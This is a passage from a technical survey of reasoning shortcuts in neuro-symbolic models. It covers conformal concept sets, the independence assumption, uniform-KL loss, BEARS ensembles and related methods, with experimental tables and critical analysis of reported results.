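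The basic procedure gives each possible answer a score that is high when the model finds the answer unlikely, such as the negative logarithm of its probability. One computes the score of the true answer on $n$ calibration examples, sorts the scores, and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as a threshold. With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 90th smallest. For a new image, the set contains every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold. Then

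$$P(\text{true answer is in the set}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This holds for any model, even a badly calibrated one, as long as the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A switch from daytime to night-time images would break this condition.

The guarantee is an average over images, so it can hold even if the sets are wrong for every image of a rare hazard. Suppose 5 of the 99 calibration images show a pedestrian, and the extractor is certain that each of those shows only a red light. The true answers for the other 94 images have scores near 0, so the threshold is also near 0 and each set contains only the extractor's reading. The sets contain the true answer for about 95 per cent of images, which satisfies a 90 per cent guarantee, but for none of the images with pedestrians. If the target is 99 per cent, the threshold becomes the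 largest of the 99 scores, which is enormous, and every set contains every possible scene, even for a clear road. The size of the set does not distinguish determined concepts from undetermined ones in either case.

The second outcome occurred on MNIST-Even-Odd. DeepProbLog's top-ranked pair of digits was right for only 13 per cent of test images, and the 90 per cent concept sets contained all 100 pairs of digits.

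COCOCO, the method of Bortolotti and colleagues, then compares the concept set with the label set. It removes concept combinations that entail no label in the label set, and labels that no combination in the concept set entails. A single pass makes the two sets consistent. The results below are for DeepProbLog with a target of 90 per cent. Training used concept labels for every dataset except MNIST-Even-Odd.

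| Dataset | Concept set size, before and after | Share containing the true concepts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 5.3 → 2.9 | 0.91 → 0.83 |
| RIVAL-10 (objects and attributes) | 6.3 → 5.9 | 0.92 → 0.84 |
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 75.1 → 53.5 | 0.90 → 0.83 |
| MNIST-Even-Odd | 100 → 12.1 | 1.00 → 0.90 |

The share falls because a wrong label set can remove the true concepts. If the concept set misses the true concepts with probability at most $\beta$, and the label set misses the true label with probability at most $\alpha$, the revised concept set contains the true concepts with probability at least $1 - \alpha - \beta$. Two sets with 90 per cent coverage therefore guarantee only 80 per cent, and this assumes that the rules are correct and complete. In RIVAL-10, some classes, such as dog and horse, have identical concepts, so the rules cannot separate them. The guaranteed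 coverage for labels there falls to 62 per cent, although the measured coverage was 89 per cent.

The improvement on MNIST-Even-Odd comes entirely from the label set and the rule of addition, not from the network's confidence in its concepts. The original concept set excluded no pairs, so the 12 that remain on average are all the pairs whose sum is in the label set. Bortolotti and colleagues include a simpler baseline that lists every combination of concepts consistent with the label set, without needing concept annotations. They prove that it keeps the label set's guarantee when the rules are sound. In the driving example, it would turn "stop" into "pedestrian, red light or both", which is exactly the confusion set for an unrestricted network. They object that such sets are larger than necessary, which is true when the network has learned something about the concepts beyond what the labels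 require.

Calibrating the concept sets requires annotations. The default method builds a separate set for each of $k$ concepts and divides the permitted error among them. BDD-OIA has 21 concepts, so with a joint target of 90 per cent, each concept's set can miss the truth in only 0.1/21, or about 0.5 per cent, of cases. By the threshold formula, this requires at least 209 annotated images per concept, because with fewer, every set has to include both "yes" and "no". A variant based on a different kind of score avoids dividing the error and lets users limit the size of the sets. On the chest X-rays, with at most two labels and five concept combinations, its concept sets contained the truth 89 per cent of the time, against a theoretical target of 77 per cent.

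Anyone who has a few hundred annotated images could also train on them. In the driving example, training with both hazards annotated in every kind of scene rules out every reading except the correct one, whereas calibrating on the same images leaves the extractor mixing up the concepts as before. Images used for training cannot then be used for calibration, because the model will usually do better on them than on new ones, so a small set of annotated images has to be divided between the two.

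## Why treating concepts as independent hides the uncertainty

The equal-probability target gives each of the three "stop" scenes (pedestrian only, red light only, both) a probability of 1/3. Most neuro-symbolic predictors cannot meet it without losing confidence in the label. Their extractors output one probability per concept and treat the concepts as statistically independent given the image, so the probability of a scene is the product of the probabilities of its concept values. If "pedestrian" and "red light" each get 2/3, the product is 4/9 for both, 2/9 for each hazard alone and 1/9 for a clear road. The predictor then gives "stop" a probability of only 8/9, even though the car should stop in all three scenes that fit the label.

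### Why systems make the assumption

In symbols, the independence assumption for $k$ concepts is

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(c_i \mid x)$$

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that assuming concepts are independent reduces the number of outputs, speeds up inference and makes systems easier to build. For the 21 yes-or-no concepts of the full dashcam dataset, an extractor that makes this assumption outputs 21 probabilities, while one that gave every combination its own probability would need about 2.1 million.

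The assumption also simplifies the sum that gives the label's probability. A system can translate the rules once into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications, and then feed it the concept probabilities for each image. For the driving rule, the circuit only has to compute

$$p(\text{stop}) = 1 - (1 - p_{\text{ped}})(1 - p_{\text{red}})$$

With 0.2 for the pedestrian and 0.9 for the red light, this gives 0.92, the same as adding up the six "stop" assignments. Complicated rules can still be a problem, because the exact computation is #P-hard in general and a circuit can grow exponentially with the rules (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*). Even so, systems that compile their rules this way "almost universally" assume that concepts are independent, according to *Moose* (Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh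 and colleagues, 2026).

An extractor that treats concepts as independent can still be right when the image determines them. Each concept's correct probability is then 0 or 1, and multiplying them gives the true combination a probability of 1. The assumption causes errors when the image leaves related concepts undetermined. Suppose a lorry hides a traffic light on which exactly one of red and green is lit. The correct output gives each colour a probability of 0.5 and "both lit" a probability of 0, but multiplying the two probabilities gives "both lit" 0.25. The same error arises when it is uncertain which interpretation of the concepts is right, even if the whole scene is visible.

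### Two digits that differ

*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a task called XOR MNIST. Each input is a pair of handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. For a network that reads each digit separately, the only shortcut is to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

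Given an image of a 0 followed by a 1, a shortcut-aware model assigns 0.5 to the pair (0, 1) and 0.5 to (1, 0). Both pairs entail the label 1, so the model is certain of the label. Each digit, taken by itself, has a probability of 0.5 of being a 1. An independent model with these same digit probabilities has to multiply them:

| Pair | Label | Shortcut-aware model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
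| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Half the independent model's probability now falls on matching pairs, so its label prediction is no better than a coin flip.

Less extreme hedging also has a cost. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the first and second digits are 1, the independent model gives the label 1 a probability of

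$$p_1(1 - p_2) + (1 - p_1)\,p_2$$

With $p_1 = 0.1$ and $p_2 = 0.9$, this is 0.82. It reaches 1 only if the model is certain that one digit is a 0 and the other a 1. Training on labels therefore pushes the model towards certainty about the digits, even though the labels don't indicate which digit is which.

Van Krieken and colleagues trained an independent model 20 times with different random seeds. All 20 runs learned to predict the label, but 11 swapped the digits and were as confident as the nine that did not. The average concept accuracy of 45 per cent and concept ECE of 55 per cent combine nine runs that were almost always right with 11 that were almost always wrong, so they do not describe any individual run.

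### How much certainty a rule demands

The 2024 paper by van Krieken and colleagues gives a general test for when an independent extractor can be unsure of a concept and still be certain of the label. The test uses implicants. An implicant is a partial list of concept values that guarantees the label whatever the other concepts are. For example, "pedestrian present" is an implicant of "stop". Its cover, the set of all scenes that agree with it, contains "pedestrian only" and "both".

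An independent extractor gives a label a probability of 1 exactly when the concepts it is certain about form an implicant of that label, meaning that their values alone entail it. This is because the extractor multiplies the concepts' probabilities, which gives some probability to every combination of the uncertain concepts. If any of those combinations entailed a different label, that label would get some probability too.

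On a "stop" image, an independent extractor that is fully confident in the label must be certain of at least one particular hazard. It can output 1 for "red light" and 0.5 for "pedestrian", but it cannot be unsure about both. Digit addition allows less doubt, because changing one digit alone always changes the sum. Even when the only training sums are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, which allow 60 readings of the digits, an independent extractor that fits the labels perfectly must be certain of every digit it sees in training.

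Treating concepts as independent also makes training harder. For an image pair with the sum 9, the best independent outputs are ten isolated points, one for each pair of digits with that sum. To get from "4 and 5" to "5 and 4", the outputs have to pass through values that make the label less likely. An extractor that can represent any joint distribution could move its probability gradually from one pair to the other without lowering the label's probability. These results concern the space of output probabilities and do not directly describe the far larger space of network weights in which training takes place.

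### Weak and complete awareness

The 2025 paper defines two degrees of shortcut awareness for a given set of label-preserving remappings. A type of model is weakly aware if it can represent at least one mixture that gives every remapping in the set some weight. It is completely aware if it can represent every mixture of the remappings.

Van Krieken and colleagues apply these definitions to the most flexible independent model possible, one that can turn an image into any list of concept probabilities. If this model fails, a bigger network with independent outputs will fail too.

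Their first theorem shows that weak awareness is possible only if the confusion set of every true concept vector equals the cover of an implicant. XOR MNIST fails this condition. The confusion set of (0, 1) contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), but changing either digit changes the label, so every implicant fixes both digits and covers only one pair. The driving rule also fails, because the confusion set of each "stop" scene has three members and the size of a cover over yes-or-no concepts is always a power of two.

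A rule that ignores some of the concepts can meet the condition. Suppose a car has to stop only for pedestrians, but its extractor also reports red lights and green lights. The labels determine whether there is a pedestrian, but they are consistent with all four combinations of the lights. An independent extractor can output 0.5 for each light, which weights the four combinations equally without lowering its confidence in the label. This makes it weakly aware. It is not completely aware, because it cannot represent a mixture of just two readings, the correct one and one that gets both lights wrong. In that mixture, the model is either right about both lights or wrong about both, so the two are not independent.

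The second theorem states that independent models are completely aware exactly when every confusion set contains either one member or two members that differ in one concept. The paper's example has two concepts and a label equal to the first. The labels therefore determine the first concept, and a single probability for the second can represent any weighting of the two readings.

Van Krieken and colleagues consider such rules meaningless in practice, but adding concept labels can produce the same situation with an ordinary rule. If pedestrians are labelled in every kind of driving scene, each confusion set has either one member or two members that differ only in the red light. An independent extractor can then represent all the remaining uncertainty, so a user who can annotate the right concept may not need a more expressive model.

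### "Independence is not an issue"

Before the 2025 paper appeared, *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Faronius and Dos Martires, 2025) disputed the 2024 paper. The 2024 paper's main example is a traffic light on which red and green must not both be lit. The loss rewards the network for satisfying this constraint, which an independent network does with probability $1 - p_{\text{red}}\,p_{\text{green}}$. The network can raise this probability to 1 by setting either $p_{\text{red}}$ or $p_{\text{green}}$ to 0, without evidence that either light is off.

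Faronius and Dos Martires objected that this loss omits half of the usual training signal because it contains no examples that violate the constraint. They tested the full loss, which includes such examples, on Traffic Lights MNIST. In this task, two handwritten digits represent the lights, with 0 for "off" and 1 for "on", and the label states whether at most one light is on. Two independent networks, one for each light, learned to read the digits almost perfectly from these labels alone. Without the violating examples, the networks predicted "both off" for every input, including pairs with both lights on. Faronius and Dos Martires concluded that the missing examples, not independence, had caused the problem.

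They also trained a single network that sees both images and outputs a probability for each of the four pairs, without assuming independence. It predicted the same one of the three permitted pairs for all three kinds of permitted input. This matches a "winner-take-all" theorem by Zombori and colleagues, which covers a one-layer network with several acceptable answers. Each training step increases the ratio of the most probable acceptable answer's probability to those of the others, so a small lead from the random starting weights can grow until one answer has nearly all the probability.

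In their reply, van Krieken and colleagues point out that Traffic Lights MNIST has no shortcut for a network that reads each digit separately. If the label says that both lights are on, both digits must be 1s, so the network can learn what a 1 looks like. If a 1 then appears beside another digit and the label says that at most one light is on, the other digit must be a 0. The network should therefore be certain about both digits. XOR MNIST does have a shortcut, and its training set contains examples of both labels, so missing negative examples cannot explain the 11 swapped runs.

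Traffic Lights MNIST also meets Wang and colleagues' condition for shared digit readers, because a pair of 0s and a pair of 1s have different labels. Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that XOR does not meet this condition.

The experiment by Faronius and Dos Martires also changed both whether the outputs were independent and what each network saw. The independent networks each saw one digit, while the single network saw both. For a network that sees both digits, the three permitted pairs are as interchangeable as the three "stop" scenes in the driving task, which allows 26 shortcuts that are not possible for networks that see one digit. The single network's failure therefore does not show that independent outputs are better, because reading the digits separately could account for the whole difference.

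Still, independent extractors can do very well when the evidence is informative enough. In one experiment by Mashkova and colleagues, a model had to identify pairs of digits that were two apart, using hints such as "even" or "prime". The independent version identified 96.1 per cent of the digits, with an ECE of 1.1 per cent. A version with an ensemble identified 89.2 per cent, and versions with a diffusion model at most 62.7 per cent.

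Faronius and Dos Martires also argue that languages such as DeepProbLog can, in principle, construct any probability distribution from independent random choices and suitable rules. For XOR MNIST, a programmer could add a fair coin flip as a third random choice, which decides whether to swap the names of the two digits. If the network reads a 0 and a 1 with certainty, the coin flip turns this into (0, 1) half the time and (1, 0) the other half, and the label is always right.

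Van Krieken and colleagues accept this but reply that somebody has to add the coin to the program, and benchmarks supply fixed programs without one. Marra and colleagues similarly describe independence as an optional modelling choice in neuro-symbolic systems, and they hold that the results about shortcuts matter precisely where a system imposes it. On this reading, the two sides largely agree about the mathematics. The theorems apply to most of the predictors that people currently build and test, but they do not limit the whole field.

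### A loss that rewards an even split

Dropping the independence assumption makes an even split possible, but the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the label's probability, does not favour it.

Van Krieken and colleagues therefore tried a second loss, which they call uniform-KL. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to compare the model's output with an even split over every concept vector that entails the label. If $C_y$ is the set of those vectors and $|C_y|$ is their number, the loss is

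$$-\frac{1}{|C_y|} \sum_{c \in C_y} \log\bigl(|C_y| \; p(c \mid x)\bigr)$$

On XOR MNIST, $C_y$ always has two members. Splitting the probability evenly between them gives a loss of 0, a split of 0.9 to 0.1 gives 0.51, and full certainty about either gives an infinite loss.

They compared three models under both losses, with 20 runs of each combination. The independent model reads each digit separately with the same network. The joint model sees both digits and outputs four probabilities, one for each pair. The autoregressive model predicts the first digit and then uses that prediction when it predicts the second:

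$$p(c_1, c_2 \mid x) = p(c_1 \mid x)\; p(c_2 \mid x, c_1)$$

It can give the first digit a probability of 0.5 and then be certain that the second is different. All figures below are average percentages.

| Model and loss | Traffic Lights: label accuracy | Traffic Lights: concept accuracy | Traffic Lights: concept ECE | XOR: label accuracy | XOR: concept accuracy | XOR: concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
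| Independent, usual loss | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.22 | 99.8 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Independent, uniform-KL | 70.6 | 46.3 | 30.2 | 51.5 | 46.3 | 28.7 |
| Joint, usual loss | 99.9 | 69.3 | 29.7 | 99.7 | 53.6 | 45.0 |
| Joint, uniform-KL | 99.9 | 75.7 | 0.77 | 99.7 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| Autoregressive, usual loss | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.09 | 99.9 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Autoregressive, uniform-KL | 99.8 | 88.8 | 15.0 | 99.9 | 51.0 | 10.2 |

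On XOR MNIST, only the joint and autoregressive models trained with uniform-KL combined accurate labels with a fairly low concept ECE. Their concept accuracy was about 50 per cent, and no model could do better on average from the labels alone. With the usual loss, the same two models were about as overconfident as the independent one, so expressive outputs alone were not enough to prevent overconfidence.

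The independent model learned nothing useful from uniform-KL. Under independence, the loss on XOR MNIST is lowest when both digit probabilities are 0.5, regardless of the images. The reported concept ECE of 28.7 per cent is puzzling. Constant outputs of 0.5 would give only about 4 per cent on digits this evenly mixed, so the trained model's outputs must have been some way from 0.5.

### When the data do determine the concepts

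On Traffic Lights MNIST, the joint model was well calibrated but needlessly uncertain under uniform-KL. Its concept ECE was just 0.77 per cent, but it classified only 75.7 per cent of the digits correctly, while the independent model classified 99.9 per cent correctly with the usual loss.

An even split would produce these figures. Suppose the four pairs are equally common and the model gives each permitted pair a probability of 1/3. When both digits are 1s, it predicts both correctly with confidence 1. For the other three pairs, it predicts 0 for each digit with confidence 2/3, and four of those six digits are 0s. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75 per cent, so its ECE is 0.

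For a network that reads both digits at once, the labels don't determine which of the three permitted pairs is correct, so this uncertainty is appropriate. But each image shows one light, so the designer could remove the uncertainty by having the network read the images separately. A low ECE doesn't show that this improvement is possible.

Uniform-KL also harmed the autoregressive model, which could learn the task. The model's concept accuracy fell from 99.9 to 88.8 per cent and its ECE rose from 0.09 to 15.0 per cent. For every pair with at most one light on, the loss is lowest when the model splits its probability evenly over three possibilities, and infinite when the model is certain of the correct one. The model probably ended up underconfident, since a perfect fit to the even split would give an average confidence of about 76 per cent, well below its accuracy.

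The autoregressive model learned Traffic Lights MNIST with the usual loss and without independent outputs, but its success depended on a specific design. When van Krieken and colleagues gave the network both digits together, it became overconfident in a single permitted pair, as the joint model did. They avoided this by letting the part that predicts the second digit see only a one-number summary of the first image.

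No combination in the table does well on both tasks. The autoregressive model needs the usual loss for Traffic Lights MNIST and uniform-KL for XOR MNIST, so the designer has to know in advance whether the task has shortcuts. Uniform-KL spreads probability over all the concept vectors that entail the label, but a shortcut-aware model should spread it only over the confusion set. In XOR MNIST, both sets contain the same two pairs. In Traffic Lights MNIST, with separate reading, three pairs entail "at most one light on", but each confusion set contains only the true pair. The loss cannot use the confusion set as its target because that set depends on the true concepts, which the training data do not include.

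For these two tasks, the designer could choose the right loss by counting the remappings before training, but many tasks mix determined and undetermined concepts. In MNIST-Half, a network that reads digits separately can work out both digits in 0 + 1 = 1, because 0 + 0 = 0 already determines which digit is 0. Uniform-KL would still train the network to split its probability evenly between (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the usual loss would reward unfounded certainty about 2, 3 and 4.

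## Methods that spread confidence over the competing concepts

A designer who trains with uniform-KL has to decide in advance where a model should be unsure. BEARS, a method Marconato and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids that decision by training several concept extractors to fit the same labels while disagreeing about the concepts. An extractor that disagreed with the others on a clear road would get the label wrong, but on a "stop" image it can replace one hazard with the other and still get the label right. The disagreement should therefore fall on the concepts that the labels leave undetermined.

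Two other methods use a single network for the same purpose. One predicts concepts in several steps, so later predictions can depend on earlier ones. The other averages a trained network's output over the symmetries of the rules.

### An ensemble that disagrees about concepts

BEARS trains its first extractor in the usual way, on labels alone, and then trains the others one after another. Extractor number $t$ maximises, on average over the training examples,

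$$\underbrace{\log p_t(y \mid x)}_{\text{fit}} + \gamma_1 \underbrace{\text{KL}\Bigl(p_t(C \mid x) \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(C \mid x)\Bigr)}_{\text{difference}} + \gamma_2 \underbrace{H\bigl(p_t(C \mid x)\bigr)}_{\text{own uncertainty}}$$

The first term is the log probability of the correct label under the rules. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new extractor's concept distribution and the average of all the extractors so far, including the new one. The third is the new extractor's own entropy. The weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ balance the terms. After training, BEARS averages the concept distributions of all the extractors, with equal weights.

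Suppose the first extractor is certain that an image of a pedestrian shows only a red light. The second extractor's terms for this image then depend on its output:

| Second extractor's output | Fit | Difference | Own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red light only" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Pedestrian only" | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Even split between the two | 0 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| "Clear road" | −∞ | 0.69 | 0 |

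The fit term rules out the clear road, which differs from the first extractor's output as much as "pedestrian only" does. If $\gamma_2$ is 0, as it was in the digit experiments, "pedestrian only" scores best, and the ensemble's uncertainty comes from extractors whose outputs are confident but contradictory.

The last two terms come from an exact identity, in which the entropy of the members' average distribution equals their average difference from it plus their average entropy. Users of ordinary ensembles apply the same split to finished predictions, but BEARS trains its members to increase both parts. BEARS also compares concepts instead of labels, so it can use the training images, whereas DivDis and D-BAT need extra images on which the networks can predict different labels.

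Averaging extractors can also represent dependence between concepts, even when each extractor treats them as independent. In XOR MNIST, one extractor can assign probability 1 to the pair (0, 1) and another can assign it to (1, 0). Their average gives each of these pairs a probability of 0.5 and gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) a probability of zero. This works only if the ensemble averages the probabilities of whole pairs. If it averaged each digit's probabilities first and then multiplied them, half the probability would go to (0, 0) and (1, 1).

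Marconato and colleagues describe BEARS as a form of Bayesian averaging, with a prior that gives every shortcut some probability and a likelihood that rules out any extractor that fits the labels badly. The comparison fits the weights less well, because a Bayesian learner would weight each reading by its prior probability, while BEARS looks for readings that differ from one another and counts them equally. Its output is therefore a more reliable guide to which readings are possible than to how probable they are.

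### How many extractors it takes

Marconato and colleagues prove that an ensemble can reach the highest possible uncertainty about the concepts with no more members than there are label-preserving remappings. MNIST-Even-Odd has 49 of these remappings, or shortcuts, and by their count the full dashcam dataset, BDD-OIA, has a number with about 900 digits. They used five extractors for the digit tasks and 20 for BDD-OIA.

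The limit is often much higher than necessary. The driving rule allows 27 remappings, but three extractors are enough for an even split if, for every "stop" image, one outputs "pedestrian only", one outputs "red light only" and one outputs "both". Even two extractors that contradict each other would lower the confidence on both hazards.

A small ensemble still limits how widely probability can spread, because $K$ members that are each certain can cover at most $K$ readings. With the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, the digit 4 can take ten values, which allows an entropy of 2.30, but five certain members can reach only 1.61. Five such members also cannot split evenly between two values, so one value gets a probability of at least 0.6.

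### Results on handwritten digits

In the MNIST-Half experiment, the network could output only the digits 0 to 4. With this restriction, three readings of the digits fit the training sums. One is correct, and the other two are shortcuts that get only 0 and 1 right. The first shortcut maps 2, 3 and 4 to 3, 2 and 3, and the second maps them to 4, 1 and 2.

Marconato and colleagues compared BEARS with dropout, the Laplace approximation, deep ensembles and probabilistic concept bottleneck models, which output a normal distribution for each concept. All results for DeepProbLog are averages over five seeds:

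| Method | Label ECE | Concept ECE | Label ECE, new sums | Concept ECE, new sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Dropout | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Laplace | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| BEARS | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

BEARS also lowered the concept ECE from 0.71 to 0.38 for the Semantic Loss and from 0.70 to 0.36 for Logic Tensor Networks. It did not improve concept accuracy. With DeepProbLog, every method in the table classified 43 per cent of the digits correctly.

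Label ECE got slightly worse, rising from 0.02 to 0.09. Label accuracy was 99 per cent, so nearly all of the error must be underconfidence. Extractors that fitted the labels perfectly would not have caused any underconfidence, so the pressure to differ probably made some members less confident about the sums.

On sums missing from the training set, DeepProbLog got only 6 per cent of labels right, with or without BEARS. DeepProbLog alone gave its wrong answers with almost complete confidence. Adding BEARS made that confidence much lower, which is the kind of warning somebody reusing the concepts would need.

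A network that is certain of every digit and right about 43 per cent of them should have a concept ECE of 0.57, but the reported value is 0.69. The accuracy and the ECE were probably not computed over the same predictions. The discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking of the methods, but it makes the size of the improvement harder to interpret.

BEARS also remained more confident than the data justify. A model that split its probability evenly over the three readings would identify 0s and 1s with certainty and give each possible value of the other digits a probability of 1/3. Even if it always picked the wrong value for those other digits, its ECE could not exceed 0.33.

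On MNIST-Even-Odd, BEARS lowered DeepProbLog's concept ECE from 0.81 to 0.25, compared with 0.69 for a deep ensemble, but raised label ECE from 0.11 to 0.21. BEARS also raised label accuracy from 71 to 93 per cent, so some of the difference between the methods may reflect better training as well as better uncertainty about shortcuts.

### Uncertainty digit by digit

Marconato and colleagues plotted a separate entropy for each digit value in MNIST-Half, because concept ECE does not show whether a model is uncertain about the right concepts. BEARS had high entropy for every value except 0, while the other methods were largely overconfident about the values with shortcuts. The Laplace approximation came closest to BEARS in overall calibration, but it did not reliably keep the entropy low for 0, especially with the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks.

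This result is the most direct evidence that BEARS places its uncertainty correctly. The main text describes 0 as the only digit without a shortcut, while the appendix also includes 1. These descriptions can both be right. A true 1 is always read as 1, but an output of "1" is ambiguous because the second shortcut also reads every 3 as 1.

For each value the network can output, the plot shows its uncertainty about whether the digit has that value, averaged over all the images. If the four training sums are equally common, splitting confidence evenly over the three readings gives 0 for the value 0, 0.08 for 1, 0.32 for 2 and for 3, and 0.24 for 4. Some uncertainty about the output "1" is therefore justified, but it should be much smaller than for the higher digits. Testing whether BEARS is wrongly uncertain about images of true 1s would require plotting its confidence by true digit.

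### Why ordinary ensembles missed the ambiguity

The deep ensembles in the experiment had almost the same concept ECE as single networks, so training must have produced one reading far more often than the others. If it had produced each of the three readings equally often, all five networks would have learned the same one in only one of every 81 ensembles. The first shortcut reads both 2 and 4 as 3, so a network that uses it has fewer digits to tell apart, which may make this shortcut easier to learn. On new sums, the standard deviation of DeepProbLog's concept ECE rose from 0.01 for single networks to 0.13 for deep ensembles, so some ensembles may have included a second reading by chance.

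Their deep ensembles already included a term that encouraged diversity, but that term did not depend on the rules. Networks can satisfy such a term without changing which images they classify as a 3.

XOR tasks give a different result because the two readings are equally easy to learn. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf trained 20 networks to tell whether two digits differ in parity, and 11 of them swapped odd and even. When they averaged the networks in two groups of ten, the ECE for the parities was 0.589 in one group and 0.005 in the other, although the groups differed by only one network. The second group was evenly divided, so the first must have had six networks with the wrong convention. The first group therefore had a confidence of about 0.6 in an answer that was nearly always wrong, and the ECE counts the whole gap between confidence and accuracy as error. A single network with the wrong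 convention has a confidence of about 0.98 in its wrong answer. Both groups' lower confidence would have warned a user, even though the networks had not been trained to disagree.

Ordinary ensembles can also reveal a split over one concept even when their average disagreement is low. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measured an average epistemic uncertainty of 0.032 to 0.037 for the concepts in bird photographs. For one prediction, however, its five detectors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, which is an epistemic uncertainty of 0.47, where the maximum is 0.69.

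### Dashcam images

On BDD-OIA, BEARS lowered DeepProbLog's average concept ECE from 0.84 to 0.58. The ECE was 0.68 with the probabilistic bottleneck, 0.79 with the deep ensemble, 0.83 with dropout and 0.85 with the Laplace approximation. With BEARS, the label score (F1) fell from 0.72 to 0.70 and the concept score rose from 0.34 to 0.42.

BEARS's ECE of 0.58 is still large. A model that gave every yes-or-no concept a probability of 0.5 could not have an ECE above 0.5, so BEARS must still have been confidently wrong about many concepts.

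The results look much better when Marconato and colleagues group the concepts by action. ECE falls from 0.75 to 0.14 for concepts related to going forward or stopping, from 0.79 to 0.10 for turning right, and from 0.59 to 0.02 for turning left. These group figures can't be averages of the errors for single concepts, because the three groups contain all 21 concepts and the averages could not all be so far below 0.58. The group figures presumably come from pooling the predictions in each group, which lets overconfidence about one concept cancel underconfidence about another. The 0.58 figure is more relevant to a user who wants to know whether to trust "pedestrian".

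### Choosing what to annotate

Uncertainty about concepts can also guide annotation. Marconato and colleagues tested this on a version of the Kand-Logic task, in which a model must decide whether a third image continues the pattern of the first two. They began with concept labels for ten red squares, because the model could not learn the task without any labelled concepts. In each round, they ranked the objects by the entropy of the model's shape and colour predictions and revealed the true values for the top ten.

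With BEARS, concept accuracy exceeded 90 per cent after 50 queries. It levelled off at about 75 per cent when objects were chosen at random or by the uncertainty of DeepProbLog alone. One would expect DeepProbLog's uncertainty to be no better than random choice, because the model is confident in its shortcuts.

Better choices may not have caused the whole improvement. There are 72 readings that rename colours, rename shapes or exchange the two. The ten red squares rule out all but eight of these, and labels for one blue square and one blue circle would leave only the correct reading. Fifty random objects would almost certainly include both. The labels in the random condition were therefore probably enough to exclude all these shortcuts, but the network did not learn the right concepts from them.

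BEARS also averages five networks, which may learn better from a few labels than one network does. The experiment did not test BEARS with randomly chosen objects, or DeepProbLog with the objects that BEARS chose. Either test would help separate the value of the queries from the value of the ensemble.

### Revealing concepts in steps

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, represent the competing readings in a single network. Their method starts with every concept hidden. The network predicts all the hidden concepts from the image and from any concepts already revealed. The method reveals some of these predictions, and the network then predicts the rest again.

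For a 0 followed by a 1 in XOR MNIST, the network can start by giving each digit a 0.5 probability of being a 1. Once the method draws a value for the first digit and reveals it, the network can be certain that the second digit has the other value. Over many repetitions, half the samples are (0, 1) and half are (1, 0), and all of them give the right label. The network treats the concepts as independent within each step, so it can still use the standard efficient calculations. The dependence between the concepts arises across steps, so revealing both digits in the same step would bring back the impossible pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

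Training resembles a fill-in-the-blanks exercise, except that nobody knows the true concepts. The method first draws a candidate set of concepts that is consistent with both the network's predictions and the label. It then hides some of them at random and trains the network to restore them. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\underbrace{\frac{\alpha'_t}{1-\alpha_t}\sum_i \log p(c_i \mid c^t, x)}_{\text{concepts}} + \underbrace{\alpha'_t \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid c^t, x)}_{\text{labels}}\Bigr] - \underbrace{H\bigl[q(c \mid x, y)\bigr]}_{\text{coverage}}$$

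Here $c$ is the candidate and $c^t$ is the same candidate with some concepts hidden. A concept is still visible at time $t$ with probability $\alpha_t$. This probability falls from 1 to 0, so its rate of change $\alpha'_t$ is negative and the first two parts are positive. The concept part penalises failures to restore the candidate. The label part penalises predictions that, together with the visible concepts, do not entail the correct label. The coverage part rewards the distribution of candidates, $q$, for including many concept combinations consistent with the image and the label.

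However, this loss does not by itself guarantee an even split. On XOR MNIST, if the visible share falls at a constant rate, a model that is certain of one reading has a loss of 0, while a model that splits evenly between the two readings has a loss of 0.23 (0.69 from the concept part, 0.23 from the label part and −0.69 from the coverage part). The label part penalises the even split because the network must predict both digits independently whenever both are hidden. Increasing the weight of the coverage part by more than a third would give the even split the lower loss, so how evenly a trained model divides its confidence can depend on its settings.

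Van Krieken and colleagues report the highest accuracy among neuro-symbolic predictors and strong calibration on their benchmarks, which include rsbench tasks and autonomous driving. The method also handled a path-planning task with too many concepts for exact calculation. Drawing valid candidates is hard in general, but manageable when a program can compile the rules into a compact circuit.

### Averaging over the symmetries of the rules

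Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf compute the equal-probability target directly. They train one network in the usual way, list the set $G$ of permutations of the concepts that leave every label unchanged, and average the network's output over all of them:

$$\bar{p}(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} p(g^{-1} \cdot c \mid x)$$

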